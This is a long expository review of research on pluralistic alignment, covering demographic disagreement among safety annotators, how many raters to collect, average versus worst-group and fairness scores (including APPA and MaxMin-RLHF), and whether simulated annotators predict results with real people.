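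In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the variation in offensiveness and safety labels for the same item lay between demographic groups, correcting for chance. They did this separately for DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE, which has annotators from 21 countries. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES.

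Even these small shares may reflect sizable gaps between groups. If two groups of equal size judge an item and half of all raters find it offensive, the share of variance explained is the square of the gap between the proportions of each group that find it offensive. A share of 6.2% then corresponds to a gap of 25 percentage points, and 1.7% to a gap of 13. Real datasets have more groups, of unequal sizes, so these conversions are only a rough guide.

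#### Predicting individuals

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about a person from the average of their group. In the example with two groups, most votes in both groups go to A, so A is the best guess for any vote. Knowing the voter's group wouldn't change that guess, despite the 16-point gap.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help predict who will find a comment toxic. They used the labels that 5,002 Americans gave to 22,360 social media comments. Their basic model combined a shared language model with a small separate layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to these groups at random.

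The real groups did no better than the random ones. On a score out of 100 that weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally, predictions for women scored 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference between the models was statistically significant for any group. But even the model without group layers had learned from each annotator's own labels, about 22 per person. Adding demographics therefore didn't significantly improve predictions when a person's past answers were available, but the experiment didn't test whether demographics help when a researcher has no past answers.

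Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, studied that question using five datasets, including DICES-350. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's rating of a text. Some versions received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, some an identification number, some both, and some neither.

Demographics improved predictions when the model was tested on new texts rated by familiar annotators. Annotators' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to those numbers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics barely helped. The gains for familiar annotators came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. The model could use such a profile like an identification number, to link that person to their ratings of other texts.

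If a simulator is trained and tested on judgments from the same people, a demographic profile can seem to predict those judgments when it merely identifies the person. The simulator may then fail on other people with the same profile.

The results are weaker evidence about gaps between groups. All the annotators were in the United States. The experiment scored predictions of individual ratings, and those scores can stay the same even when groups differ. DICES-350 also has too few members of each group for a model to learn much about the group's views.

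#### Predicting groups and disagreement

Wang and colleagues argue that such studies underestimate demographics because they score predictions one person at a time. If the personal differences between annotators are independent, the expected squared error in predicting the average judgment of n people is:

error = the model's own error + (variance of personal differences) / n

The second term can be large enough to hide any improvement in the first for one person, but it is small for a large group, so the improvement becomes visible.

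Their results fit this account. They had nine language models predict whether each annotator would find a text offensive, with and without a demographic profile. Balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, was 58.7% without profiles and at most 58.9% with them. When they averaged each model's predictions over all the annotators of a text, profiles reduced the squared error from 0.191 to about 0.13.

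Part of that improvement may come from profiles making the model's answers vary, rather than from the demographic information in them. A model that sees only the text predicts the same yes-or-no answer for nearly every annotator, so its predicted average is close to 0% or 100%. If 30% of people find the text offensive, answering "no" for everyone gives a squared error of 0.09. Answering "yes" for a random 30% would reduce the error almost to zero without any knowledge of which annotators find the text offensive. A test with shuffled profiles would show how much of the improvement comes from this variation.

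A more direct test measured whether the models could predict when a group would react to a particular text more or less strongly than it usually does. The models did best when they reasoned explicitly about the profile, but even then they were right less than 4 percentage points more often than chance. That is too small an improvement to show which groups would object to which responses.

Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, predicted how much annotators would disagree about a text, rather than each annotator's answer. Using five datasets, they found that including the annotators' demographics improved the predictions. They then replaced the real annotators' traits with 28 artificial combinations of gender and ethnicity. They interpreted a large change in predicted disagreement as a sign that it depended on who judged the text, and no change as a sign that the text itself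 was controversial. This is an inexpensive way to look for texts that need a more diverse group of annotators. It works only if the model has learned how traits relate to judgments, and the 2025 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues shows that traits can improve a model's predictions even when it hasn't learned that relationship.

### More items or more raters

A developer with money for 1,000 judgments could ask one person about each of 1,000 items or 100 people about each of 10. With N items and K raters per item, the uncertainty in the overall average is roughly:

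variance of the average = (variance between items) / N + (variance between raters of an item) / (N × K)

This assumes every judgment comes from a different person. The budget fixes N × K, so spreading the judgments over more items reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports that choice, since it found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

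A single rating per item shows nothing about how people split on it, however. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the trade-off with a statistical simulator of raters:

1. For each item, the simulator draws the proportion of people who would give each answer. It uses a Dirichlet distribution fitted to a real dataset, such as DICES.
2. It draws K human responses from those proportions, and K responses for an AI model, A, from the same proportions. A therefore matches the population except for chance.
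3. It mixes random noise into the proportions and draws the responses of another model, B, from the result, so B is worse by a known amount.
4. It scores both models against the human responses and compares the difference with what two equally good models would show. The researchers repeated the sampling 1,000 times.

For each of the five sets of ratings tested, 1,000 responses or fewer were enough to tell the models apart reliably on at least one measure. The smallest totals that worked almost always had more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual three to five. Extra raters helped measures that compare the full distribution of answers more than they helped accuracy, which uses only the most popular answer. An earlier simulation study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more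 reproducible results than fewer responses on more items.

These findings and the 2024 ranking study needn't conflict. The ranking study had only three ratings per item and compared using one with using two, so it couldn't test the effect of 20 or 100. How many ratings to collect per item also depends on whether the developer wants an average score or the split of opinion on each item.

The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* draws every response separately, so its raters' views don't persist from one item to the next. A population with firm preferences and one without them would look identical in it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracks raters' behavior across items. On one measure of error, this raised the best number of raters per item for the DICES dataset from 40 to 100. A related method, in which separate sets of raters handled batches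 of items, raised the best number for a toxicity dataset from 9 to 20. Reliable results also required larger annotation budgets.

Lasting differences between people matter even more when the goal is to compare groups. Suppose some raters call 30% of conversations unsafe and others 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across people. With the 23 Black and 25 white raters in DICES-350, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a margin of error of about 11 points even if everyone rated an unlimited number of conversations, so reducing it would require more raters. If money is short, Homan and colleagues recommend using more raters per item and having each rater judge fewer items.

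### Large effects on particular topics

How much demographic groups disagree can depend on the subject of the conversation. In one DICES conversation, the user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters considered this unsafe. They suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

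With groups this small, chance could produce such a gap in a few of the 350 conversations. But the topic gives a reason to expect one in advance, and other studies support that expectation. Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 paper cites evidence that people tend to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic. Homan and colleagues cite a study in which annotators' demographics, attitudes and beliefs were more strongly related to how often they flagged anti-Black posts than to how they rated vulgar ones.

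An average over all topics can hide such effects. If two equal groups differed by 40 points on a tenth of the items and agreed on the rest, group membership would explain only about 1.6% of the variation per item, assuming half of all raters flagged each contested item. That is within the 1.7% limit that Wang and colleagues found for DICES. Homan and colleagues' models would probably also miss the pattern, because they allowed the effect of race to vary with collection phase or the severity of the harm, but not with the individual conversation.

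The small average effects are a reason not to use demographic profiles for every prompt. Profiles can create gaps between groups that hardly differ, as they did for men and women in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. The evidence favors looking for group differences on prompts about a group's history, religion or treatment by others.

#### Values and experience

Even where groups differ, the demographic trait may not be the cause. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Experience may also matter. Homan and colleagues describe a large study of toxicity ratings in which people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to rate posts as toxic.

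In the example with two groups, suppose everyone who favors A does so because of a particular value, which 80% of one group and 60% of the other hold. Among people who share the value, group membership makes no difference to the vote. A simulator given people's values would predict their votes much better than one given only their group, and adding the group to the values wouldn't improve its predictions.

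The 16-point gap between the groups would still exist even if a value explained it, and a model that always wrote B would still disappoint more people in one group than in the other. Demographic groups can therefore be a sensible way to report whom a model serves badly but a poor basis for simulating what individuals want.

Moral values are hard to use to explain disagreement between annotators. Most datasets record age and gender, but few record values. Survey questions about values can also be too similar to the judgments they are meant to explain. If a survey asks people whether racist jokes are harmful and then has them rate racist jokes, a strong correlation between the two explains little about why they hold that view.

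### Data that would settle the question

A better study would have many people from each group judge the same pairs of responses. It would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap on a single pair when opinion is nearly evenly divided. Covering 12 combinations of age and ethnicity would therefore take about 4,800 people. This is expensive but feasible, since the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected about 5,000 choices per prompt.

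The pairs should include both ordinary requests and topics on which researchers expect particular groups to differ. The researchers should record those expectations before collecting any votes. Otherwise, they could search hundreds of pairs for a large gap and then invent a reason for it.

Each person should judge some pairs again several weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order. If a person's two votes on a pair agree no more often than the votes of two different people, there is no sign of stable disagreement for demographics to explain. If a person's own votes agree much more often, researchers can estimate how much of the stable disagreement is between groups, using a model that lets each group's effect vary from pair to pair.

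Participants should also answer questions about their values and relevant experiences, preferably in a separate session before they see any responses. Researchers could then compare the judgments of people from different groups who gave similar answers. If the gap between the groups remains, demographics carry information that the answers didn't capture. If it disappears, researchers should base simulated annotators on values and experiences, in the proportions each group reports. Either way, they should test the predictions on people whose judgments weren't used to build the model, so that it can't succeed by matching a rare combination of traits to one person's known judgments.

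## Average, worst-group and fairness scores

A researcher who has an alignment score for every group still has to decide whether the model serves them all, and the answer depends on how the researcher combines the scores. The average score is the mean of the group scores, and the worst-group score is the lowest of them. A fairness index measures how equal they are. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, used this one:

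fairness index = 1 / (1 + CoV²)

The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the group scores divided by their mean. The table compares three hypothetical models, each with scores from three groups on a scale of 0 to 1.

| | Group scores | Average | Worst group | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Model 2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.7 | 0.996 |
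| Model 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1 |

For Model 1, the standard deviation is about 0.141 and the mean is 0.8, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.177 and the index is 1 / 1.031, or 0.97.

Each model scores best on one measure. Model 3 has a perfect fairness index even though it serves every group badly. Critics of equality as a goal call this problem leveling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains their objection that less inequality isn't desirable if it comes from making the better-off group worse off.

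The index is also hard to interpret. If one of two groups scores half as high as the other, the index is still 0.9. It also changes if a researcher measures mismatch instead of match. Model 1's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 then become distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the index drops from 0.97 to 0.67.

### Averages over groups and over people

An average score can count every group equally or every person equally. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of worst-group training, shows how much this matters. It used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on both groups' choices. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices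 and 42% of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

The average of the two group scores fell from 68.6% to 56.8%. But if each person had counted equally, the average would have risen slightly, to 68.9%, because the majority's small gain would have outweighed the minority's large loss.

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a remedy based on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximize the welfare of whoever is worst off. Their method sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each, and at every training step updates the language model only for the group with the lowest reward. In one test, the minority's win rate against the original model was 60%, compared with 45% after ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, and the majority's was 57.5%, compared with 55.1%. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the majority's gain could easily be due to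 chance, but the method showed no sign of helping one group at the other's expense.

### How APPA weights the groups

A training step that uses only the worst-off group ignores the other groups' feedback. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tried to avoid this by giving every group some weight and the worst-off groups the most.

Their method depends on PluralLLM, the predictor from their 2025 paper. This small model takes a few survey questions with a group's answers and predicts how the group would answer another question. The groups train it together with FedAvg. On groups left out of training, it scored about 4% higher than a version trained on all the data in one place. Srewa and colleagues also report that it converged 46% faster, measured in rounds. Each federated round had six local passes, so the federated version didn't necessarily take less compute to train.

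APPA freezes this predictor and uses it to train a language model:

1. Each client is a group: a country in GlobalOpinionQA, or a US demographic group in OpinionQA.
2. The server fine-tunes a language model on the most common answer to each survey question across all groups.
3. The model then answers survey questions in one of two ways. It either estimates the share of people who would choose each option or ranks the options by popularity.
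4. Each group compares the model's answer with the predictor's estimate of the group's own answer. It returns a reward between 0 and 1, with 1 for a perfect match.
5. The server combines the rewards into one number and updates the model by reinforcement learning.

For each group, the server keeps a running history of its rewards, made up of 80% of the old history and 20% of the latest average. The weights come from these histories:

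weight of a group = exp((1 − history) / 0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

Every 0.1 by which a group falls behind another multiplies its relative weight by about 2.7. With histories of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the third group gets 91% of the weight and the others get 4.5% each. With histories of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the third group gets 58%. The server then calculates:

combined reward = log(average over groups of exp(weight × reward))

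This usually gives the groups with the largest weights the most influence. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true for every answer, because the exponential also increases the influence of groups whose current reward is high. A group's weight falls as its history improves. Once the fairness index reaches 0.99, the server switches to a plain average.

### Results by dataset and model

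Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with average aggregation, which uses the mean of the groups' rewards, and minimum aggregation, which uses only the lowest. They tested three small models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. Each cell below lists the average score, then the worst-group score. The scales differ between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task and model | Average aggregation | Minimum aggregation | APPA |
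|---|---|---|---|
| **GlobalOpinionQA, shares** | | | |
| Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| **GlobalOpinionQA, rankings** | | | |
| Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
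| **OpinionQA, shares** | | | |
| Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| **OpinionQA, rankings** | | | |
| Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA did best on both measures in every comparison on GlobalOpinionQA. Its results on OpinionQA were mixed. When Qwen estimated shares there, minimum aggregation had the higher average score, 0.823 against 0.780, which Srewa and colleagues attribute to the model's small size. On the rankings, minimum aggregation did slightly better for the worst-off group with Llama and Qwen, and average aggregation had the best average with Gemma. Many of these differences are small, and the results don't include margins of error.

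The paper's headline claim is that APPA improved worst-group alignment by up to 28% over average aggregation. That figure matches Gemma's rankings on GlobalOpinionQA, where the worst-group score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with average aggregation. But Gemma scored 0.434 before any of this training, so APPA improved on the original model by about 6%. Most of the 28% difference arose because average aggregation lowered the score. On the OpinionQA rankings, the worst-group scores for Gemma and Qwen were slightly higher after the initial fine-tuning (0.318 and 0.239) than after any of the three kinds of reinforcement learning.

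Minimum aggregation rarely produced the best worst-group score. This is probably because it uses the lowest reward for each answer, and the least satisfied group changes from question to question. Raising those minimums therefore doesn't necessarily raise the overall score of the group that does worst.

The fairness index sometimes rose while the scores fell or grew further apart. When Qwen estimated shares on GlobalOpinionQA, average aggregation raised the index from 0.939 to 0.969 but lowered the worst-group score from 0.723 to 0.706 and the average score slightly. With Gemma, APPA raised the index from 0.939 to 0.999, but the gap between the average and the worst country's score grew from 0.010 to 0.018.

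This can happen because APPA calculates the index for each question and then averages the results, whereas PluralLLM calculates it from each group's overall score. Suppose one country scores 0.9 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. The index is 0.8 on each question, but the countries' overall scores are equal, so PluralLLM's method would give 1. Fairness indices from two papers can therefore measure different things even when the formula is the same.

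The model also gives every group the same answer, because its prompt is about what "a typical group" would choose and doesn't name one. For example, when 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians put a strong economy before democracy, a model that answered 62% would miss both by 21 points. If the score depended only on the size of the miss, the index for these two countries would be a perfect 1, although the answer fit neither country.

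### An earlier comparison

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) had already tested an adaptive method. That study used only Gemma and international survey data, and also tested maximum aggregation, which uses the reward of the best-served country.

The adaptive method often tied with the others or lost. In the ranking task, when training rewarded the Borda score (which gives credit for each option in the right position, and more for the top ones), the adaptive method had the highest average (0.61) and the highest fairness index (0.95). But its worst-served country scored 0.45, compared with 0.47 under average aggregation. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive method's worst-group score, but its table lists that figure as the average.

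Some of the ties probably occurred because the adaptive method was also taking a plain average. This version switched to one once the fairness index reached 0.9, and for some rewards the index was above that before reinforcement learning began. With cosine similarity, the index started at 0.97, and the adaptive method had the same average (0.28) and worst-country score (0.19) as average aggregation on one measure of rank agreement. APPA's higher threshold of 0.99 keeps the weights active for longer.

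Maximum aggregation produced the highest worst-country Borda score, 0.44, when training rewarded another measure of rank agreement, although it should have been the worst choice for neglected countries. This suggests that the countries' targets were similar enough for a model to improve its score for one country by matching another's target. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset "may be relatively conducive to cross-group alignment" and call for tests on more conflicting preferences.

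### What the final scores measure

The final APPA scores come from survey questions held out of the language model's training, but the targets were still PluralLLM's predictions. Srewa and colleagues state that they used the predicted distributions for both training and evaluation because each country had answered only some of the questions. The December study scored its models against the same kind of predictions.

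If 60% of Nigerians chose an answer and the predictor estimated 45%, a model that answered 45% would get a perfect score and still be wrong by 15 points. APPA's results are therefore evidence that it can bring a model closer to several simulated targets at once, but they don't establish which country's people the model represents worst, because the predictor may be less accurate for some countries than for others. If the predictor makes countries look more alike than they are, a single answer will appear to suit them all better than it does. Srewa and colleagues could have checked this by scoring the models separately on the questions that people in each country actually answered.

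### Should the worst-off group decide?

Supporters of worst-group scores argue that averaging preferences during training leads models to neglect some groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls this a procedural failure because a single averaged objective systematically disadvantages minority groups even before deployment. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) argues that, for a method that learns from pairwise choices, a guarantee about the whole population doesn't protect these groups either. It adds that protecting each group is harder when groups overlap, because a person may belong to several but receives only one model's responses.

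*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about collecting data when a simulator labels most comparisons and a developer can afford human labels for only some. Allocating those human labels to maximize average label quality can leave one group's needs unmet, even when a different allocation would have met every group's needs.

The main objection to a worst-group score is that it ignores everyone else. Suppose a model scores 0.60 for one group and 0.90 for each of 99 others. A change that raises the first group to 0.61 and lowers the others to 0.70 improves the worst-group score, but few people would want it. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes a similar weakness in using the minimum to measure welfare across individuals, since one person with a welfare of zero makes the minimum zero, however well everyone else is doing.

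The lowest score may also belong to a group that no single response can satisfy. Suppose the members of one group disagree so much that no model could score above 0.65 with them, and a model scores 0.60. For another group, the model scores 0.70, but 0.95 was possible. Improving the worst-group score means focusing on the first group, which can gain only 0.05. Minimax regret, one of the alternatives compared in *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), would favor the second group because it measures how far each group's score is from the best possible for that group, and the second group's gap is 0.25.

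Developers can also choose a rule between the average and the minimum. Ding and colleagues use a formula in which a parameter, ρ, controls how much more an improvement counts for someone who is badly served:

welfare = sum over people of [priority × (score + 0.5)^ρ / ρ]

With equal priorities and ρ at 1, maximizing welfare is the same as maximizing the average. As ρ becomes more negative, the best choice approaches the one that maximizes the minimum. At −5, a value used in their experiments, a small improvement counts about four times as much for someone at 0.6 as for someone at 0.9. The formula makes the compromise between the average and the minimum explicit, but somebody still has to choose ρ. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, finds that methods of this kind reduce dominance by some groups but that their behavior depends strongly on the welfare formula.

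No experiment can settle that choice. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate the factual question of what people believe from the moral question of how a system should act on those beliefs. A model meant to estimate public opinion should weight groups by population, while a public service might reasonably put the worst-served group first. They conclude that no averaging rule is right for every purpose and researchers should choose one that fits the claim they want to make.

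#### When the lowest score is noise

A worst-group score is especially vulnerable to sampling error because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model was equally accurate, at 80%. Chance alone would typically put the lowest observed score at about 65%. A developer who retrained the model to help that group would be fixing a problem that didn't exist, and might make the model worse for the other groups.

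Lum and colleagues showed that common measures of the gap or spread between groups are too high on average, for the same reason. For the variance, the excess is easy to calculate:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the result. Lum and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether people have high incomes. Before the correction, the model's ability to identify high earners seemed to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups. Afterwards, the results were consistent with there being no difference.

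That doesn't show that the model served the groups equally well, since small samples can hide a real gap as easily as they can create a false one. Leaving small groups out would remove much of the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalize already marginalized people. It is better to report each group's size and margin of error, and to collect more judgments from any small group with a low score. Collecting more judgments doesn't require giving the group more influence over the model. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out that a group's share of the sample and its weight in the final decision are separate choices, so a developer can survey 1,000 members of a small minority and still weight their judgments by the group's share of the population.

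## Do results from simulated groups hold for real people?

A training method that serves every simulated group well may still fail with real users. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, August 2026) tests the same methods on simulated clients and on real annotators, which allows a direct check. Each method trains one or more shared reward models, and each client then fine-tunes a copy on its own choices.

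The 40 simulated clients form four groups that differ in their preferences for explanation level (elementary or PhD) and humor. The groups are equal in size in one version and unequal in the other. GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs of responses that differ in either explanation level or humor, and a client always chooses the response its group prefers.

The real clients are 34 annotators from the Reddit summary collection that Wu and colleagues divided by worker. Kim and colleagues held back 50 of each client's comparisons for testing. A model's accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the summary the client chose.

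### How a model with 50% accuracy can adapt in ten steps

After 200 rounds with the balanced groups, FedAvg's shared model predicted only 50.4% of choices correctly, about the same as guessing. No shared model could have done much better. A model that always favors the funnier response is right for the 20 clients who like humor and wrong for the other 20, so it averages 50%. Always favoring the more serious response gives the same average. FedAvg's accuracy was about 20% for clients who wanted elementary explanations without humor and about 80% for those with the opposite tastes.

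To predict a client's choice, a model has to identify which response is funnier or simpler and which kind the client prefers. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging the clients' models affects these two abilities differently. It strengthens the ability to recognize humor, because every client's model has to learn it, but largely cancels the clients' conflicting preferences for and against humor. The shared model can then tell the responses apart but only slightly favors one of them, so each client has little to change.

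The size of the necessary change depends on the model's margin:

margin = score of the response the client chose − score of the other response

A positive margin means a correct prediction. The table shows the average margin on each model's wrong predictions before fine-tuning, and the results after ten steps of fine-tuning.

| Shared model | Margin when wrong | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy before and after |
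|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, balanced groups | −15.8 | 21% | 50.5% → 52.2% |
| FedAvg, balanced groups | −2.3 | 92% | 50.4% → 93.5% |
| FedAvg, imbalanced groups | −27.0 | 2% | 61.8% → 61.8% |
| FedAvg, imbalanced groups sampled equally | −3.7 | 91% | 55.0% → 92.4% |

Pooled training mixes all the clients' records on one server. Its model also started near 50%, but its scores for the two responses were much further apart, so correcting a typical mistake meant changing the gap between the scores by about seven times as much.

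Group imbalance has a similar effect on FedAvg. Three-quarters of the clients now prefer elementary explanations, though humor still divides them evenly. Half of the pairs concern the level of explanation and half concern humor, so the best possible average for a shared model is:

0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5%

FedAvg came close to this limit by strongly favoring elementary explanations. Its average accuracy was therefore higher than with balanced groups, but it was a much worse starting point for the minority. Fast adaptation returned when Kim and colleagues changed only how they chose clients for each round, taking one from every group and a fifth client at random.

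That remedy requires knowing the groups. The team's own method, FedGD, is designed to find them. For half of the training rounds, it maintains several models and regularly assigns each client to the one that best predicts its choices. It then discards those models and trains a new shared one, sampling equally from the groups it found. FedBiscuit instead keeps a separate model for each group.

Imbalance slows FedAvg down but may not stop it from learning. With 400 rounds instead of 200, its accuracy on the imbalanced groups was 90.6% after ten fine-tuning steps. Some of that improvement could be luck, because the final model may partly reflect which clients took part last. Only five clients take part in each round, and in about 22% of rounds none of them would prefer PhD-level explanations.

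### The same methods on real annotators

The next table gives accuracy after 400 rounds and a set number of fine-tuning steps. Soft-FL is a variant of FedBiscuit in which each client trains a weighted blend of the group models.

| Method | Balanced simulation, 80 steps | Imbalanced simulation, 80 steps | Real annotators, 80 steps | Real annotators, 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 58.05 | 58.70 | 52.12 | 54.59 |
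| Pooled training | 55.40 | 62.60 | 57.06 | 61.00 |
| FedAvg | 94.70 | 93.80 | 61.53 | 63.00 |
| FedBiscuit | 71.45 | 80.80 | 58.53 | 57.06 |
| Soft-FL | 71.30 | 86.20 | 58.71 | 57.00 |
| FedGD | 94.30 | 93.75 | 61.71 | 64.41 |

FedGD reached about 94% accuracy on the balanced simulation and 64% on real annotators. The simulated clients follow a rule consistently, but real annotators sometimes contradict themselves, so no method could reach 100% on their data. The base model was also small, with half a billion parameters. With Gemma-2B, FedGD's accuracy on the same annotators rose to 72%, so the 30-point gap doesn't only reflect how unrealistic the simulation is.

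The benefit of choosing a better method also shrank with real annotators. FedGD beat pooled training by 39 points in the balanced simulation but by only 3 on real annotators. A developer deciding whether FedGD is worth the extra work would reach very different conclusions from the two results.

The ranking also changed, with FedBiscuit beating pooled training by 16 points in the balanced simulation but losing to it by 4 on real annotators. This is probably because the real annotators agreed more. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that each of the five people who contributed most to the same Reddit collection agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of comparisons. When people agree this much, pooling their choices provides more data with few contradictions, while dividing them into groups gives each model less data for little benefit. In the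 balanced simulation, the contradictions were so damaging that clients did better training alone than starting from the pooled model.

A developer who relied on the simulation could also have chosen the wrong settings. On the imbalanced simulated groups, FedBiscuit's accuracy rose from 73.5% with two group models to 80.8% with four. On real annotators, it fell from 58.9% to 57.1%, although a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

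#### How firm is the reversal?

Which method scores higher on the real annotators depends on the number of fine-tuning steps. Kim and colleagues report final results after 80 steps for the simulation and 240 for the real annotators. After 80 steps on the real annotators, FedBiscuit was still ahead of pooled training, 58.5% to 57.1%, but pooled training later overtook it.

For the six methods in the table, the imbalanced simulation's ranking has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the real ranking after 80 steps and 0.71 with the real ranking after 240, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. For the balanced simulation, the figures are 0.83 and 0.60. The longer fine-tuning may be the fairer test of real annotators, because their choices are harder to learn. But without simulated results at 240 steps, it isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from using real people.

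The results also come from a single training run. With 1,700 test comparisons across the 34 annotators, two methods with equal underlying accuracy could differ by about 3 points by chance. The final gap between pooled training and FedBiscuit is slightly larger, at 3.9 points. FedGD's lead over FedAvg is within that margin, at 1.4 points, or 24 comparisons. FedGD also led FedAvg with two larger models, by 1.8 and 0.9 points, which makes a small real advantage more plausible. The 3-point estimate doesn't include random variation in training, which only repeated runs could measure.

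Fifty comparisons per person are far too few to identify which annotator is served worst. At 60% accuracy, one person's score has a margin of error of about 14 points. The standard deviation across annotators was 6 to 9 points, depending on the method, and chance alone would produce about 7.

The simulated and real annotators judged different kinds of text, and the real annotators had more data on average, though the amount varied between them. Spotting a joke may also be easier than predicting which summary someone will prefer.

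### A second comparison, with a warning about safety

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of fitting reward models to individuals, using two simulated populations and the five Reddit annotators. One simulated population had directly opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The other came from PersonalLLM, with each of eight reward models simulating one user.

When simulated users strongly disagreed, the methods' accuracy differed by as much as 36%. On the Reddit summaries, which were judged by five real annotators, all but one of the methods performed about equally well. The best method on all three datasets trains one reward model to learn both what users share and how each differs. The worst on all three shows a language model a few of a user's earlier choices and has it predict another. The simulations therefore identified the best and worst methods for the real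 annotators, but greatly exaggerated how much the choice of method would matter.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether adapting a reward model to one user damages its other abilities. They started with a model that already did well on safety and reasoning, then fine-tuned it separately for each user. Scores on tests of those abilities fell by up to 20% for simulated users but stayed largely stable for the real annotators.

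The decline is a useful warning about what can happen when a model adapts to extreme preferences, but it doesn't show how often real users would cause it. The results from five people who judged Reddit summaries also can't show that personalization is safe, because their choices gave the model little reason to change its behavior on dangerous requests. Both comparisons use the same Reddit collection, whose workers met to agree on standards, so neither shows how simulations perform when real groups strongly disagree.

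### Training models on real groups' feedback

Judgments about harm are a better place to look for such disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from an "uncensored" model so that participants would see some offensive ones. All groups drew from the same 1,761 pairs of prompts and responses, so differences in their ratings are less likely to come from differences in topic.

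Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds. On that reading, if a woman had a 50% chance of rating a response above a certain level of toxicity, a man would have about a 45% chance.

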